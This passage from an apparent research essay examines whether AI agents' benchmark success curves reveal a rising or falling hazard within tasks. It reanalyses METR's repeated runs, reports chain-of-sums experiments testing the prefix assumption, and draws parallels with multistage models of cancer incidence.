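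Pooling can hide a rising hazard, but it can't create one. Gurland and Sethuraman (1994), in *How Pooling Failure Data May Reverse Increasing Failure Rates*, note that a mixture of groups with falling hazards always has a falling hazard. They also show that the pooled hazard can fall even when each group's hazard rises or stays constant. In one example, 70% of the units have a rising hazard, following a Weibull curve with a shape of 1.5, and the other 30% have a low, constant hazard. The pooled hazard starts to fall while half of the Weibull units are still working. An engineer who saw only the pooled data would conclude that the units become more reliable with age.

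If a success curve implied a hazard that rises over some range, that would be evidence that the hazard rises within at least some tasks, as long as the mix of tasks stayed the same at every length. A falling hazard is much weaker evidence that the hazard falls within individual tasks.

### What repeated runs add

METR's repeated runs show how much tasks of the same length differ. Nguyen and Fithian calculated how often an agent's runs at a task would all succeed or all fail if the runs were independent and human time alone determined the agent's chance of success. Under those assumptions, about 60% of the sets of runs would be unanimous, since many tasks are far too easy or far too hard for a given agent, but 83% actually were.

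This is good evidence that frailty is large in METR's data. Some of it must be specific to each agent, because Nguyen and Fithian gave every task its own difficulty, shared by all agents, and still had to allow for extra agreement between one agent's runs on the same task.

Agreement between runs also makes it possible to estimate k. If two runs are independent and each passes with probability p, both pass with probability p². In Zhao's model,

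p² = exp(−2Z × (t/s)^k) = exp(−Z × (2^(1/k) × t/s)^k)

The last expression is the chance that a single run passes a task 2^(1/k) times as long with the same frailty. Averaged over all tasks, the probability that two runs both succeed is S(2^(1/k) t).

If the hazard is constant, passing a task twice is therefore as hard as passing a task of twice the length once. If the hazard rises with k = 2, passing twice is only as hard as passing a task 1.41 times as long once, because the later part of a long task is riskier than the early part. The table shows the predictions for tasks at the 50% horizon when β = 0.8. The last column applies the same identity to eight runs, with 8 in place of 2.

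| Within-task shape (k) | Hazard within a task | Two runs both pass | Eight runs all pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Falling | 33% | 11% |
| 1 | Constant | 36% | 16% |
| 2 | Rising | 43% | 30% |

All three cases have the same success curve. For comparison, two runs of the same task would both pass 25% of the time if every task at the horizon were equally hard, and 50% of the time if the agent always passed half the tasks and always failed the rest.

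GPT-5 passed all eight runs on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, which suggests a k well above 1. If its β were 1 and the hazard within each task were constant, it would pass all eight on only one task in nine.

Zhao also cites *The reliability gap* (Merlet Echavarría, 2026), which reports the task length at which four runs have a 50% chance of all succeeding. With a constant hazard, the ordinary 50% horizon should be four times this length. Averaged over models, it was only 2.3 to 2.4 times as long. In Zhao's model, this ratio corresponds to a k of about 1.6.

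The comparison between two runs and one run of a task twice as long doesn't depend on the Weibull formula. If an agent passes one-hour tasks twice in a row more often than it passes two-hour tasks once, the average hazard within tasks must grow at some point, though not necessarily throughout the task.

### METR's runs reanalysed

Zhao applied this method to both of METR's public data releases. Time Horizon 1.0 has about 42,000 runs and Time Horizon 1.1 about 24,000. The two releases share 155 tasks, most of the tasks in each, so they are not independent. Zhao counted a model as frontier if its 50% horizon was at least 100 minutes, which gave five models in the first release and ten in the second.

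The next table shows how many frontier models had a 95% confidence interval for k entirely above 1, which means a rising hazard. The totals vary because Zhao couldn't estimate k for every model in every analysis.

| Analysis | Time Horizon 1.0 | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| All tasks weighted equally | 5 of 5 | 6 of 10 |
| Only pairs of runs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
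| Only tasks that people were timed on | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| Only tasks with estimated human times | no estimate | 0 of 6 |

Zhao found no interval entirely below 1 in 626 combinations of model and analysis. The repeated runs therefore don't support the idea that the hazard falls within tasks, though they don't prove that it never does.

Four frontier models appear in both releases. The table gives β and k for each, with 95% intervals for k in brackets.

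| Model | β in 1.0 | β in 1.1 | k in 1.0 | k in 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.07 | 0.90 | 2.6 (1.4–5.4) | 1.9 (1.2–3.5) |
| GPT-5 | 1.11 | 0.79 | 3.7 (2.1–8.5) | 2.2 (1.3–3.8) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 2.2 (1.3–4.9) | 2.8 (1.8–4.8) |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.88 | 0.87 | 4.1 (1.7–26) | 1.9 (1.2–3.6) |

GPT-5's success curve implies a hazard that rises at first in one release but falls from the start in the other. Zhao gives no confidence intervals for β, and METR may have changed more than the tasks between the releases. Still, treating the slope of a success curve as a fixed property of an agent would be unwise. The estimates of k are also imprecise, since most of the intervals start just above 1 and end between 3 and 5.

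Runs that METR launched together may share a cause of failure, such as a server problem, which would make their outcomes agree more often and make k look too large. Comparing only runs from different batches avoids this problem, but in the second release only five frontier models had enough such runs. Three of the five had intervals entirely above 1, compared with nine of ten in the main analysis. This drop looks worse than it is, because Claude 4 Opus had already missed in the main analysis and the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 barely changed, from 1.9 to 1.8, with an interval that only just reached below 1.

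**Tasks that people were timed on.** This result is more damaging. Having fewer tasks widens the intervals, which must explain some of the drop from nine models to none, but the estimates also changed. Across all the models Zhao could analyse in the second release, the median k was about 1.5 with every task included, 1.3 with only the timed tasks and 1.0 with only the estimated ones. Random errors in human times should make k look smaller, so leaving out the estimated tasks should have raised it, but it fell. Since k was lower in both parts than in the whole, some of the apparent rise may come from combining two kinds of task. Zhao mentions errors in the human times and a changing mix of tasks as possible explanations, but could not establish which was responsible.

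### The assumptions behind k

The reanalysis depends on several assumptions that METR's data can't confirm.

- Once we know how hard a task is for an agent, its runs must be independent. To bring a frontier model's k down to 1, the remaining correlation between runs would have to be at least 0.26 in the second release and 0.57 in the first. These are large values, but Zhao's test for correlation within batches was too weak to exclude them for the frontier models in the first release.
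- The mix of easy and hard tasks must be the same at every length. If long tasks are harder per hour than short ones, k will come out too high.
- The success curve must be log-logistic. Zhao also tried a curve with no fixed formula, but the resulting intervals were too wide to be useful.
- METR's decisions about which runs to repeat or exclude must not depend on how hard the tasks turned out to be. Benchmark developers often remove tasks that every model passes or every model fails. In Zhao's simulations, this made k look smaller, so it could create the appearance of a falling hazard.
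- The first steps of a long task must be as hard as the same steps on their own, which is the prefix assumption.

Zhao partly checked the frailty model using groups of three runs, which provide a second estimate of k. The two estimates differed significantly for one of the ten frontier models in the second release and for none of the five in the first, so the frailty model describes the agreement between runs fairly well. This check can't show that the frailty model is right about what happens during a run, because all of the data are final scores.

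An anonymous study under review, *The declining hazard reported for AI agents is a pooling artefact* (2026), independently reached a similar conclusion. According to Zhao, it also used METR's repeated runs, but it estimated the distribution of frailty without assuming a formula for it, and again found shapes above 1. The agreement makes a mistake in Zhao's statistical method less likely, but it doesn't support the assumption, made in both studies, that task difficulty is unrelated to task length.

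The anonymous study also shows that when that assumption is false and the hazard multiplier grows as a power of task length, the method measures k plus the exponent of that power. Suppose every task has a constant hazard, but a task four times as long has twice the hazard per hour. The multiplier then grows with the square root of length, and the method gives 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, which is about the median across all models in the second release. A modest increase in hazard per hour with task length could therefore account for a typical estimate, but the increase would have to be steeper to explain GPT-5's.

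The case for a falling hazard within tasks is therefore much weaker than the fitted values of κ made it seem. The repeated runs favour a rising hazard, but they don't rule out a constant one, so a single error may still be enough to make a run fail.

### Second cancers in the same person

Cancer researchers also have to separate each individual's risk from the pattern in the population, and some do it in a similar way. Just as an agent can attempt the same task a second time, a person who has had cancer in one kidney has another kidney with the same genes and much the same history.

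*Single rate-limiting event of carcinogenesis* (Yasui and Liu, 2025) used American registry data on 140,566 people with cancer in one kidney, of whom 2,316 developed cancer in the other at least a year later. The risk in the second kidney stayed constant for decades, whatever the person's age at the first diagnosis, though it seemed to decline in later years for people first diagnosed at older ages. Yasui and Liu attribute this decline to deaths from other causes and small numbers. Earlier studies had found the same constant risk of breast cancer in patients' second breast, and in their twins and other female relatives.

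A constant risk in a pooled group could hide rising individual risks, as it can for agents. But fewer than 2% of the patients developed a second kidney cancer, so very few high-risk people left the group that way. Pooling probably didn't distort the result much, unless a small minority had most of the risk.

These findings conflict with the usual reading of Armitage and Doll, in which each person's risk keeps rising as a power of age. In 2000, Julian Peto and Thomas Mack proposed instead that a susceptible woman's risk of breast cancer rises to a high level by an age that varies between families, and then stays constant. Yasui and Liu extend this Peto–Mack postulate to other cancers. In their model, a person's risk rises as Armitage and Doll described until it reaches a plateau, when only one step remains and the rate of that step is constant.

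The risk in the whole population can keep rising because people reach the plateau at different ages. For pancreatic cancer in women, one of Yasui and Liu's best fits has seven stages and three groups, whose risk levels off at 0.5% per year at ages 65, 75 and 85. The groups contain 2.6%, 5.7% and 11.4% of women, and everyone else has a negligible risk. These figures imply about 36 cases a year per 100,000 women at age 65, 68 at age 75 and 98 at age 85. The overall rate almost triples over those 20 years, although the first group's risk stays at 0.5% per year.

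Mixing therefore makes an agent's hazard seem to fall when it may be constant or rising within tasks, but makes cancer risk seem to keep rising after many individuals' risk has levelled off. The effects differ because more of the high-risk group drops out in the agent's case. At an agent's 50% horizon, half of the runs have failed, mostly on the harder tasks, so the remaining runs are increasingly on easy ones. But pancreatic cancer removes only about 10% of the highest-risk women in 20 years, even at the plateau. The population's rate is then close to a simple average of individual rates, and it rises until all the women have reached the plateau. Each woman's risk did increase earlier in life, and mixing makes that rise last longer in the population's rate.

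Once people can differ in this way, the age curve is much weaker evidence of the number of stages. Yasui and Liu repeated their fits with 10 and 13 stages, which fit about as well as seven for most of the cancers they studied. For pancreatic cancer in women, 10 was slightly better. The population data don't determine the height of the plateau either, since doubling it to 1% per year and halving the size of each group gives an identical fit.

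The model can fit so many curves partly because it has up to six groups whose sizes can be adjusted. Its fit to steadily rising curves is therefore weak evidence that individual risk levels off, although it can't fit the curves for Hodgkin lymphoma and testicular cancer, whose rates peak and then fall. The data on cancer in a second kidney or breast are much stronger evidence, because they come from following the same people over time.

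## Whether a long task is a short task continued

Reading a success curve as a survival curve relies on the prefix assumption, that a long task's first steps are as hard as they would be on their own. Ord's conclusion that hazard falls "as a task goes on" depends on this assumption, and so does the evidence from repeated runs that hazard may rise within tasks.

### Why final scores rarely test the assumption

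Suppose an agent completes 80% of one-hour tasks and 50% of two-hour tasks, and all tasks of the same length are equally hard. The table gives three ways this could happen.

| | Same first hour | Harder throughout | Hardest at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hour tasks completed | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Two-hour tasks on track after one hour | 80% | 71% | 60% |
| Share of those then completed | 63% | 71% | 83% |
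| Two-hour tasks completed | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Hazard within two-hour tasks | Rises | Constant | Falls |

The prefix assumption holds only in the "same first hour" column. Final scores give only the completion rates, which are identical in all three columns, so they can't show whether the hazard rises, stays constant or falls.

Zhao proves that the problem is general. If making a task longer never raises the agent's chance of completing it, we can always draw a single survival curve through the success rates. A model in which every task is the beginning of a longer one then fits the results perfectly, whatever happened in the early steps, so more tasks, more runs or a better statistical method won't solve the problem.

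Final scores can refute the assumption in a few cases. Survival can't increase, so a higher success rate on longer tasks would contradict the assumption. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine older models on following a hidden chain of links using tool calls. Qwen2.5-7B succeeded 7% of the time with four links and 33% with 16. But the published rates look like fractions of 15 runs, so the increase could easily be due to chance.

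Repeated runs can expose other contradictions. Suppose an agent always passes half of the 24-step tasks and always fails the rest, but has a 50% chance on every 48-step task. The average is 50% at both lengths, yet the 48-step tasks can't be continuations of the 24-step ones, because half of them would then begin with a task the agent always fails.

If long tasks are harder from their first step, however, success falls more steeply with length, as it would if the hazard rose during a task. Final scores therefore usually can't reveal the most plausible violation.

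### How extra difficulty adds to the measured shape

Zhao shows how the two explanations combine. Let H(s | c) be the hazard accumulated over the first s steps of a task of length c, which is −ln of the probability of getting that far without failing. For a short length a and a longer length b,

log [H(b | b) / H(a | a)] = log [H(b | b) / H(a | b)] + log [H(a | b) / H(a | a)]

Final scores can measure only the left side. On the right, the first term is the growth in hazard within the longer task, and the second is how much harder the shared steps are in the longer task. Dividing both sides by log(b/a) turns the terms into shapes.

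In the example above, the measured shape is about 1.6 in every column. If the first hour of a two-hour task is the same as a one-hour task, the full 1.6 comes from within the task. If two-hour tasks are harder throughout, 1.0 comes from within the task and 0.6 from the extra difficulty. If they are hardest at the start, 0.4 comes from within the task and 1.2 from the extra difficulty. A measured shape well above 1 can therefore come from tasks in which the hazard falls over time.

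The anonymous study's result is for the special case where difficulty grows as a power of task length, so the second term adds the same amount to the shape at every length.

### Testing the assumption with chains of sums

A direct test requires tasks that start the same way and a record of whether each run was still correct at a fixed step. Zhao built these from chains of simple sums, using a prompt from *A model of errors in transformers* (2026). The model receives a starting number x₀ and two lists of coefficients, and calculates

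xₖ = aₖxₖ₋₁ + bₖ

for each step k. If x₀ is 2 and the first coefficients are 3 and 1, for example, x₁ is 7. Every result is between 0 and 9, and a program can check each one. A 24-step task is the first 24 steps of a 48-step task, with the same numbers.

Zhao preregistered four experiments, three on Qwen3-8B and one on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. Both models reasoned before answering. Each experiment used 100 new instances, with eight runs per instance at each length. Tasks of 24 steps had proved too easy for gpt-oss-20b in a trial, so its tasks had 48 and 96 steps.

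| Experiment | Lengths | Fall in accuracy on the shared steps | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 15.5 points | 10.7 to 20.1 |
| 2, Qwen3-8B, same settings | 24 and 48 | 14.0 points | 9.8 to 18.4 |
| 2, Qwen3-8B, less random output | 24 and 48 | 12.8 points | 8.3 to 17.6 |
| 3, Qwen3-8B, less random output | 24 and 48 | 9.5 points | 5.1 to 14.1 |
| 4, gpt-oss-20b | 48 and 96 | 31.5 points | 26.0 to 36.7 |

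In the first experiment, 697 of 800 runs got the first 24 steps right when those were the whole task, but only 573 did when the task had 48 steps. Accuracy was lower in the longer version for 65 instances and higher for 17. If length made no difference, each instance would be equally likely to have higher accuracy in either version. Zhao randomly reversed the signs of the differences 20,000 times, and the average was almost never as large as the real one.

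On Qwen3-8B, the extra failures mostly came late in the shared steps. In the second experiment, which used less random output, accuracy on the 48-step task was practically the same as on the 24-step task after six steps, 2 points lower after 18 and 12.8 points lower after 24. Of the runs that reached step 19, 1.8% failed by step 24 when the task ended there, and 13.4% did when it continued to step 48. The prefix assumption therefore failed, even though the longer task wasn't noticeably harder from the first step.

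### Why the shared steps became harder

The longer task has longer lists of coefficients and asks for more results. To separate these effects, Zhao added versions with the long lists and an extra sentence asking for only the first half of the results. The table splits the fall in accuracy into its parts, and a negative number means accuracy improved.

| | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the extra sentence | −3.3 points | 3.3 points |
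| Longer lists | 11.5 points | 16.9 points |
| More results requested, without the extra sentence | 1.3 points | 11.4 points |
| Total | 9.5 points | 31.5 points |

Longer lists were the largest part for both models. For Qwen3-8B, they added only 144 tokens (words or pieces of words) to the prompt, far too few to strain the model's memory. But the model also wrote 1.42 times as much, so the errors could come from looking up numbers in a longer list or from reasoning for longer.

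Asking for more results had no clear effect on Qwen3-8B but a large one on gpt-oss-20b. Some of that effect may come from the 69 of 800 long runs that gave no readable answer, which Zhao counted as failures. Even if all 69 had been right on the shared steps, total accuracy would still have fallen by at least 22.8 points, and the effect of asking for more results would still be at least 2.7 points.

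The effect occurs even when no step depends on the one before. When Zhao wrote out every sum in full, so that the model needed neither its previous result nor the lists, Qwen3-8B still lost 3.6 points on the first 24 sums.

Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, found something similar with unrelated questions. They selected questions that a model had answered correctly in all three attempts, then put several in one prompt. With ten hard science questions, Claude Opus 5's accuracy fell by about 7 percentage points. Models generally reasoned less about each question as the number of questions grew. The typical trend implies that, with ten questions, a model does about 29% as much reasoning per question as it does with one. Reduced reasoning can't fully explain the results for Zhao's chains, because Qwen3-8B wrote more per step in the longer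 version, 195 tokens compared with 144.

### The hazard within a single run

Hazard can rise within a run even if the prefix assumption fails. Researchers can use checkpoints to study this without comparing tasks of different lengths. If hazard accumulates no faster in the second half of a 48-step task than in the first, an instance with probability p of surviving 24 steps has a probability of at least p² of surviving all 48. In the Qwen3-8B experiments, average success was between 49.5 and 63.2 percentage points below the average of p². For gpt-oss-20b, the shortfall at 96 steps was 13.2 points.

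Zhao's check requires only that runs of the same instance are independent. It shows that hazard accumulated faster in the second half for some instances, though not necessarily for most. A run counted as failed at its first wrong result, so the rise can't have come from runs needing several errors to fail.

Zhao then estimated the shape in two ways, both allowing for differences between instances. The first used only the data that a benchmark like METR's provides, which is the final result for each instance at a single length. The second followed runs within the 48-step task. In the second experiment, where the output was less random, the estimate was 7.45 (95% interval 5.85 to 9.4) from final results and 4.20 (4.0 to 4.45) from within runs.

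The estimate from final results was higher in all five comparisons on Qwen3-8B. In simulations where the prefix assumption held, a gap this clear in the same direction appeared in only 1 of 240 attempts. The size of the gap is less reliable, because the method tended to overestimate the shape in some tests on artificial data.

### From chains of sums to agents

These experiments cover two open models and one artificial task, with no tools, files or feedback. Task length here is the number of requested steps, which is different from the time a human would take. Results also varied between sets of instances of the same task. With the same model and settings, the failure rate on steps 19 to 24 of a 24-step task was 1.8% in the second experiment and 5.4% in the third.

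The experiments therefore show that the prefix assumption can fail, but not that it fails for METR's tasks. Longer software tasks probably come with larger codebases and longer instructions, which could make even their first steps harder. But they might also begin with more routine preparation than short tasks do, which would make the measured shape too low.

*Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a comparison that would work for real agents. Researchers would test an agent on each stage of a task from a clean starting point, multiply the success rates, and compare the result with the agent's success rate on the whole task. An agent that makes each of four repairs 80% of the time should complete all four about 41% of the time. If it completes all four only 10% of the time, something besides ordinary compounding must be lowering its success rate.

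On ChainSWE, a benchmark of successive software bugs, agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started from correct code and 36.5% when they started from their own earlier changes. This suggests that an agent's own work can make later stages harder, so the hazard really does rise during a run. It doesn't show whether the first bug is harder when others follow it. Comparing how often agents fix the first bug with and without later ones could show this, because they have no earlier work at that point.

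### Studies that follow agents step by step

Several studies record when something first goes wrong in a run, but the event is often not a failure. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) applied standard survival analysis to 84,540 runs of a 20-step game in which agents could take a small reward immediately or wait for a larger one. About 6% took the small reward at the start, and 18% had taken it by the end. The hazard therefore fell from about 6% to an average of 0.7% per step after that. These figures combine eight models and 64 sets of conditions, so differences between groups could explain much of the fall.

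In *MedCTA* (2026), a test of medical agents, the event is a departure from a reference sequence of actions. GPT-4o still matched the sequence in 33% of tasks after one step, 18% after two and 2% after three. An agent can leave the reference sequence and still give the right answer, so these percentages aren't a survival curve for success.

Recording actual errors doesn't solve the problem either. In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) annotated 2,790 runs by research agents and found errors in 36.9% of the successful ones. In failed runs, the first error was most likely to occur near the beginning or the end.

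Mittal reports that accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, and interprets this as a rising hazard. But those averages include steps taken after an agent had made an error, so the decline may partly reflect errors that follow other errors.

Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, measures hazards correctly, though for a model without tools. Qwen3-8B processed 400 records one at a time, and Serval scored three parts of the task separately. The hazard of an error in recognising duplicate records rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. The hazard of an error in processing the current record stayed at roughly 0.4% per step, and the model never miscounted the records.

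Some of the rise came from differences in the later steps. A record could repeat one from 150 or 300 steps earlier only if the run had already gone that far. When the gap was 5 or 40 steps, the model missed 7 of 120 duplicates in the first half and 4 of 100 in the second. The model also wrongly labelled new records as duplicates much more often later in the run, perhaps because it had seen more records to confuse them with. The hazard can therefore rise within a run because the work changes, even if the model hasn't become worse at the same work.

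The most detailed evidence on real coding tasks comes from Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*. They restarted the agent many times from different points in each of 47 failed runs on SWE-bench Verified and measured how its chance of success changed. The largest drop typically came 28% of the way through the run, often before the agent had edited any code.

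In 17 runs, one drop accounted for at least half of the total loss, and in the other 30 the loss was more spread out. Spread-out loss fits accumulating errors better than a single fatal error, but an agent that gradually commits to one wrong diagnosis could also produce it. In simulations based on the measured curves, the method found the exact step of the drop only 28% of the time.

Shen and colleagues studied only failed runs on tasks the agent sometimes passed, so their results don't give a hazard for agents in general.

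### What a benchmark would have to record

To test the prefix assumption, a benchmark must include short and long tasks with comparable openings and record whether each run is still correct at checkpoints fixed in advance. Recording the time of the first error as well would show how the hazard changes within a run. Running the same instance at two lengths gives the most precise comparison but isn't essential. When Zhao used half of the instances at each length, the test still detected the effect in all 200 random splits of the second experiment and in 76% of splits of the third.

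Automatic tests would be better than labels from someone reading the transcript. Shen and colleagues asked four AI models to mark the first mistake in each failed run, then measured the agent's chance of success before and after many of the marked steps. The chance of success didn't drop at 67% of the steps they measured. Labels may also get worse as runs get longer. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), models were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate at finding the first error in the longest quarter of runs. This could distort any comparison between short and long tasks.

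*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) already grades subtasks automatically in runs that average about an hour and a half. Researchers could use grades like these to test the assumption if the tasks also came in shorter versions with the same opening.

How researchers lengthen a task matters too. In Wang and colleagues' study of more than 3,100 runs, tasks lengthened by inserting steps soon stop matching their short versions. Tasks made by joining separate tasks are more useful here, because researchers can compare the first task in each with the same task on its own.

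*SlopCodeBench* (2026) avoids the problem in another way. The agent builds a program through a series of checkpoints, adding a new feature to its own earlier code at each one. It receives the instructions for each feature only when it reaches that checkpoint, so its work on the first feature can't depend on how many will follow. Stopping after three checkpoints therefore gives exactly the three-checkpoint version of the task, and success at successive checkpoints could be read as a true survival curve.

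## Whether a rising hazard fixes the number of errors

Suppose a benchmark built like *SlopCodeBench* gave the exact hazard within runs, and the hazard rose. A single fatal error arriving at a constant rate could not explain the rise, but a growing context could, because it raises the hazard even when one error is enough to make a run fail. Even if we ruled out a growing context, the curve might not show whether it takes two errors or seven. Cancer researchers have had good incidence curves for seventy years, and they have fitted them with every number of stages from two to seven.

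### Two stages and a growing clone

Armitage and Doll (1957), in *A Two-stage Theory of Carcinogenesis*, replaced their own six or seven stages because no direct experimental evidence pointed to more than two. In the new model, the first change makes a cell multiply slightly faster than its neighbours. Its descendants form a growing clone, and cancer begins when any cell in the clone undergoes the second change. The hazard is

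λ(t) = Np₁ × [1 − exp(−(p₂/k)(e^(kt) − 1))]

where N is the number of cells at risk, p₁ and p₂ are the yearly rates of the two changes, and k is the growth rate of the clone.

Until late in life, this is roughly proportional to e^(kt) − 1. On log-log axes, the curve's slope is close to kt once kt is large, so it depends on age and how fast clones grow. Death rates for cancers of the stomach, intestine, rectum and pancreas gave an average k of 0.13 per year, so a clone doubles about every five years. The table gives the slope calculated from the formula, with p₂/k set to 0.0001, one of the values Armitage and Doll used.

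| Age | 25 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 74 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-log slope | 3.4 | 5.2 | 6.3 | 6.9 | 4.1 |

The slope averages about six over much of adult life, although the model has only two stages. Armitage and Doll fitted such curves by eye and judged that they fit no worse than straight lines, but did not think this proved the two-stage theory. They also noticed that raising p₁ and lowering p₂ by the same factor hardly changes the curve, so they could estimate k and the product Np₁p₂ from the data, but not N, p₁ or p₂ separately.

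A larger sample of deaths can reveal the bend in the two-stage curve. Ashley (1969), in *The two "hit" and multiple "hit" theories of carcinogenesis*, used 36,236 deaths from stomach cancer among women in England and Wales. Plotted against age on log-log axes, the death rates lay very close to a straight line from age 35 to 80, with a slope of 5.83, and Ashley rejected the two-stage model. If both changes were about equally likely, the best two-stage fit also implied that oddly few stomach cells could be at risk, only about 30,000, enough to cover three square millimetres.

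A good enough curve can therefore reject a particular model without fixing the number of errors. The deaths had ruled out exponential growth, but Ashley also considered clones that grow with the square or cube of time, as they might if they spread over a surface or filled a solid. These clones do give a straight line, and they reduce Ashley's own count from seven changes to four or five.

An agent's error can spread too. The agent that built a website in the wrong directory, for example, repeated its mistake with every file it wrote. Suppose that the number of places relying on a wrong assumption doubles every ten minutes, and that one further slip at any of them makes the run fail. Two errors are then enough for failure. But while both errors are still rare, Armitage and Doll's formula, which estimates the number of errors needed as the slope plus one, gives 3.4 after half an hour and 5.2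 after an hour. The estimate is close to two only in the first few minutes, before the mistake has had time to spread.

### Two to five stages on one curve

*A new look at multi-stage models of cancer incidence* (Lian and Durrett, 2018) compares four models that Luebeck and Moolgavkar published in 2002, each fitted to the incidence of colorectal cancer in women. The models have two, three, four and five stages, and in all of them, cells that need one more change to become cancerous multiply. All four fit very well, and the three-stage and five-stage curves are almost indistinguishable. The table shows the fitted rates of the changes, per cell per year.

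| Stages | Change 1 | Change 2 | Change 3 | Change 4 | Change 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0000000045 | 0.00000014 | | | |
| 3 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 0.00000088 | | |
| 4 | 0.0000013 | 0.000001 | 6.3 | 0.0000013 | |
| 5 | 0.0000013 | 0.000001 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.0000019 |

In the four-stage fit, a cell waits only two months on average for its third change. In the five-stage fit, it waits about 13 months for each of the middle two. These waits hardly matter over a lifetime, so both models behave as if they had three stages. In the two-stage fit, extremely slow changes make up for the missing stage. Luebeck and Moolgavkar had preferred four stages, but Lian and Durrett prefer three because that fit has the most believable rates.

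Data from older people wouldn't settle the number of stages. Lian and Durrett prove that the hazard eventually rises in a straight line over a long period in every model of this kind with three or more stages.

Even when we know the number of stages, the hazard curve does not determine all the model's other parameters. The two-stage model has five parameters: the number of cells, the rates of the two changes, and the rates at which altered cells divide and die. Its hazard depends on only three combinations of these, so very different parameter values can give exactly the same hazard at every age, and no amount of incidence data can distinguish them.

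Independent measurements of the rates can help. Little (2010), in *Cancer models, genomic instability and somatic cellular Darwinian evolution*, reviews fits to colon cancer in which models without growing clones needed five or six stages and mutation rates at least 100 times higher than those measured in experiments. A two-stage model with growing clones needed rates at least 100 times lower than those measured, and a three-stage one came closest to them. But Little points out that experiments measure mutations in one gene, while a "change" in the model might be a fault in any of several genes, so the true rate for a stage could be much higher than the measured one.

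Researchers could run the same check on agents. An agent with a given horizon must make errors more often if failure takes more of them, so researchers could measure the error rate in its runs and compare it with the rates calculated earlier for one, two and three required errors. Annotators would also mark errors that could never contribute to a failure, which is the reverse of Little's difficulty. In the study of research agents described earlier, more than a third of successful runs contained errors.

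Fast stages are likely in agents because one error can bring on the next, and an error that follows quickly hardly affects the slope. The equivalent in cancer is genomic instability, where an early mutation makes later ones more frequent. According to Little, models with and without this feature fit American colon cancer data equally well. Other researchers found stronger evidence for instability in nearly the same data, probably because they used more biological knowledge in the fit.

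### Correction and shorter routes

Error correction can also obscure how many errors it takes to make an agent fail. The power law still holds at first if one change is reversible, and Billings and colleagues also state, without proof, that it holds when a cell can return to the start from any stage. Both results apply only until corrections have had time to affect the hazard.

Correction can make different mechanisms produce the same hazard curve. In the three-state model from *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated at each step (q), and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing (b) and a 25% chance of recovering (r). An agent that never recovers, with q = 0.46% and b = 32.5%, has exactly the same survival curve, because the curve depends only on q + r + b and q × b, which are 0.33 and 0.0015 for both agents. Even perfect hazard data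 would therefore not show whether an agent ever corrects a mistake.

Correction also makes the number of errors hard to infer from the hazard. In the earlier example of an agent that corrects each error after about three minutes, the hazard levelled off at 0.17 per hour when failure took two simultaneous errors. If failure took three, the hazard would level off at about 0.009 per hour. It would be just as flat, and a single fatal error that occurred at that rate could produce the same level.

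The shortest route to failure determines the power, but most failures may happen another way. Suppose that an agent makes a fatal error once every 20 hours on average, and a lesser error every hour, two of which make a run fail. Fatal errors contribute most of the hazard for only the first three minutes. By the 50% horizon, at about an hour and a half, they have caused 12% of the failures. The slope at the very start would correctly show that one error can be enough, but an engineer who then worked only on fatal errors would not address the other 88% of those failures.

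### Ex-smokers and the missing consensus

A model that fits a curve may still fail when conditions change. If smoking causes early changes in lung cells, the multistage model predicts that the extra risk will stay roughly the same after a person quits, because those changes remain. Freedman and Navidi (1989), in *Multistage models for carcinogenesis*, found that ex-smokers' risk drops, quite unlike this prediction. They thought the multistage model might provide "a family of curves" that often fit cancer data without capturing the biology, though they did not regard their results as conclusive. Some people quit because they are already ill, which raises the risk among recent ex-smokers and exaggerates the later fall.

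An equivalent experiment on an agent would be to cause extra errors for part of a run and then stop. Suppose an agent with a one-hour horizon needs two errors to fail, and its error rate is doubled for the first 15 minutes. Just after the rate returns to normal, the hazard would still be 54% higher than in undisturbed runs, because more of the surviving runs would already contain one error. If one error is enough to cause failure, the hazard would return to normal at once. If the agent corrects its errors, the excess would fade over the time it takes to correct them, much as ex-smokers' risk fades.

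The speed of the response can also help indicate the number of stages. According to Little, changing any rate in a two-stage model with growing clones changes the cancer rate almost immediately, and only models with three or more stages allow a delay. For uranium miners exposed to radon, a three-stage model fitted somewhat better than a two-stage one.

Half a century after the multistage theory appeared, Hornsby, Page and Tomlinson wrote in *What can we learn from the population incidence of cancer?* that there had never been a consensus on the nature and number of the steps. They attributed this partly to the simple pattern of incidence, which had prompted many bold conclusions about mechanisms.

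Estimates for colorectal cancer vary widely. *Numbers of mutations to different types of colorectal cancer* reports that five to seven mutations are consistent with the age curve. *Genetic Progression and the Waiting Time to Cancer* (2007) cites theoretical arguments for as few as three, and a sequencing study that estimated that up to 20 mutated genes might play a causal role in a single tumour. These numbers may all be right, because a gene can contribute to a tumour without being necessary or slow to mutate.

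Some researchers still infer the number of events from the slope. *Mathematical bridge between epidemiological and molecular data on cancer and beyond* (2025) adds one to a slope of 2.5 for bladder cancer and concludes that the disease needs three or four events. This number agrees with a list of genes known to drive bladder cancer, which is some support, but researchers have room to choose which genes to count.

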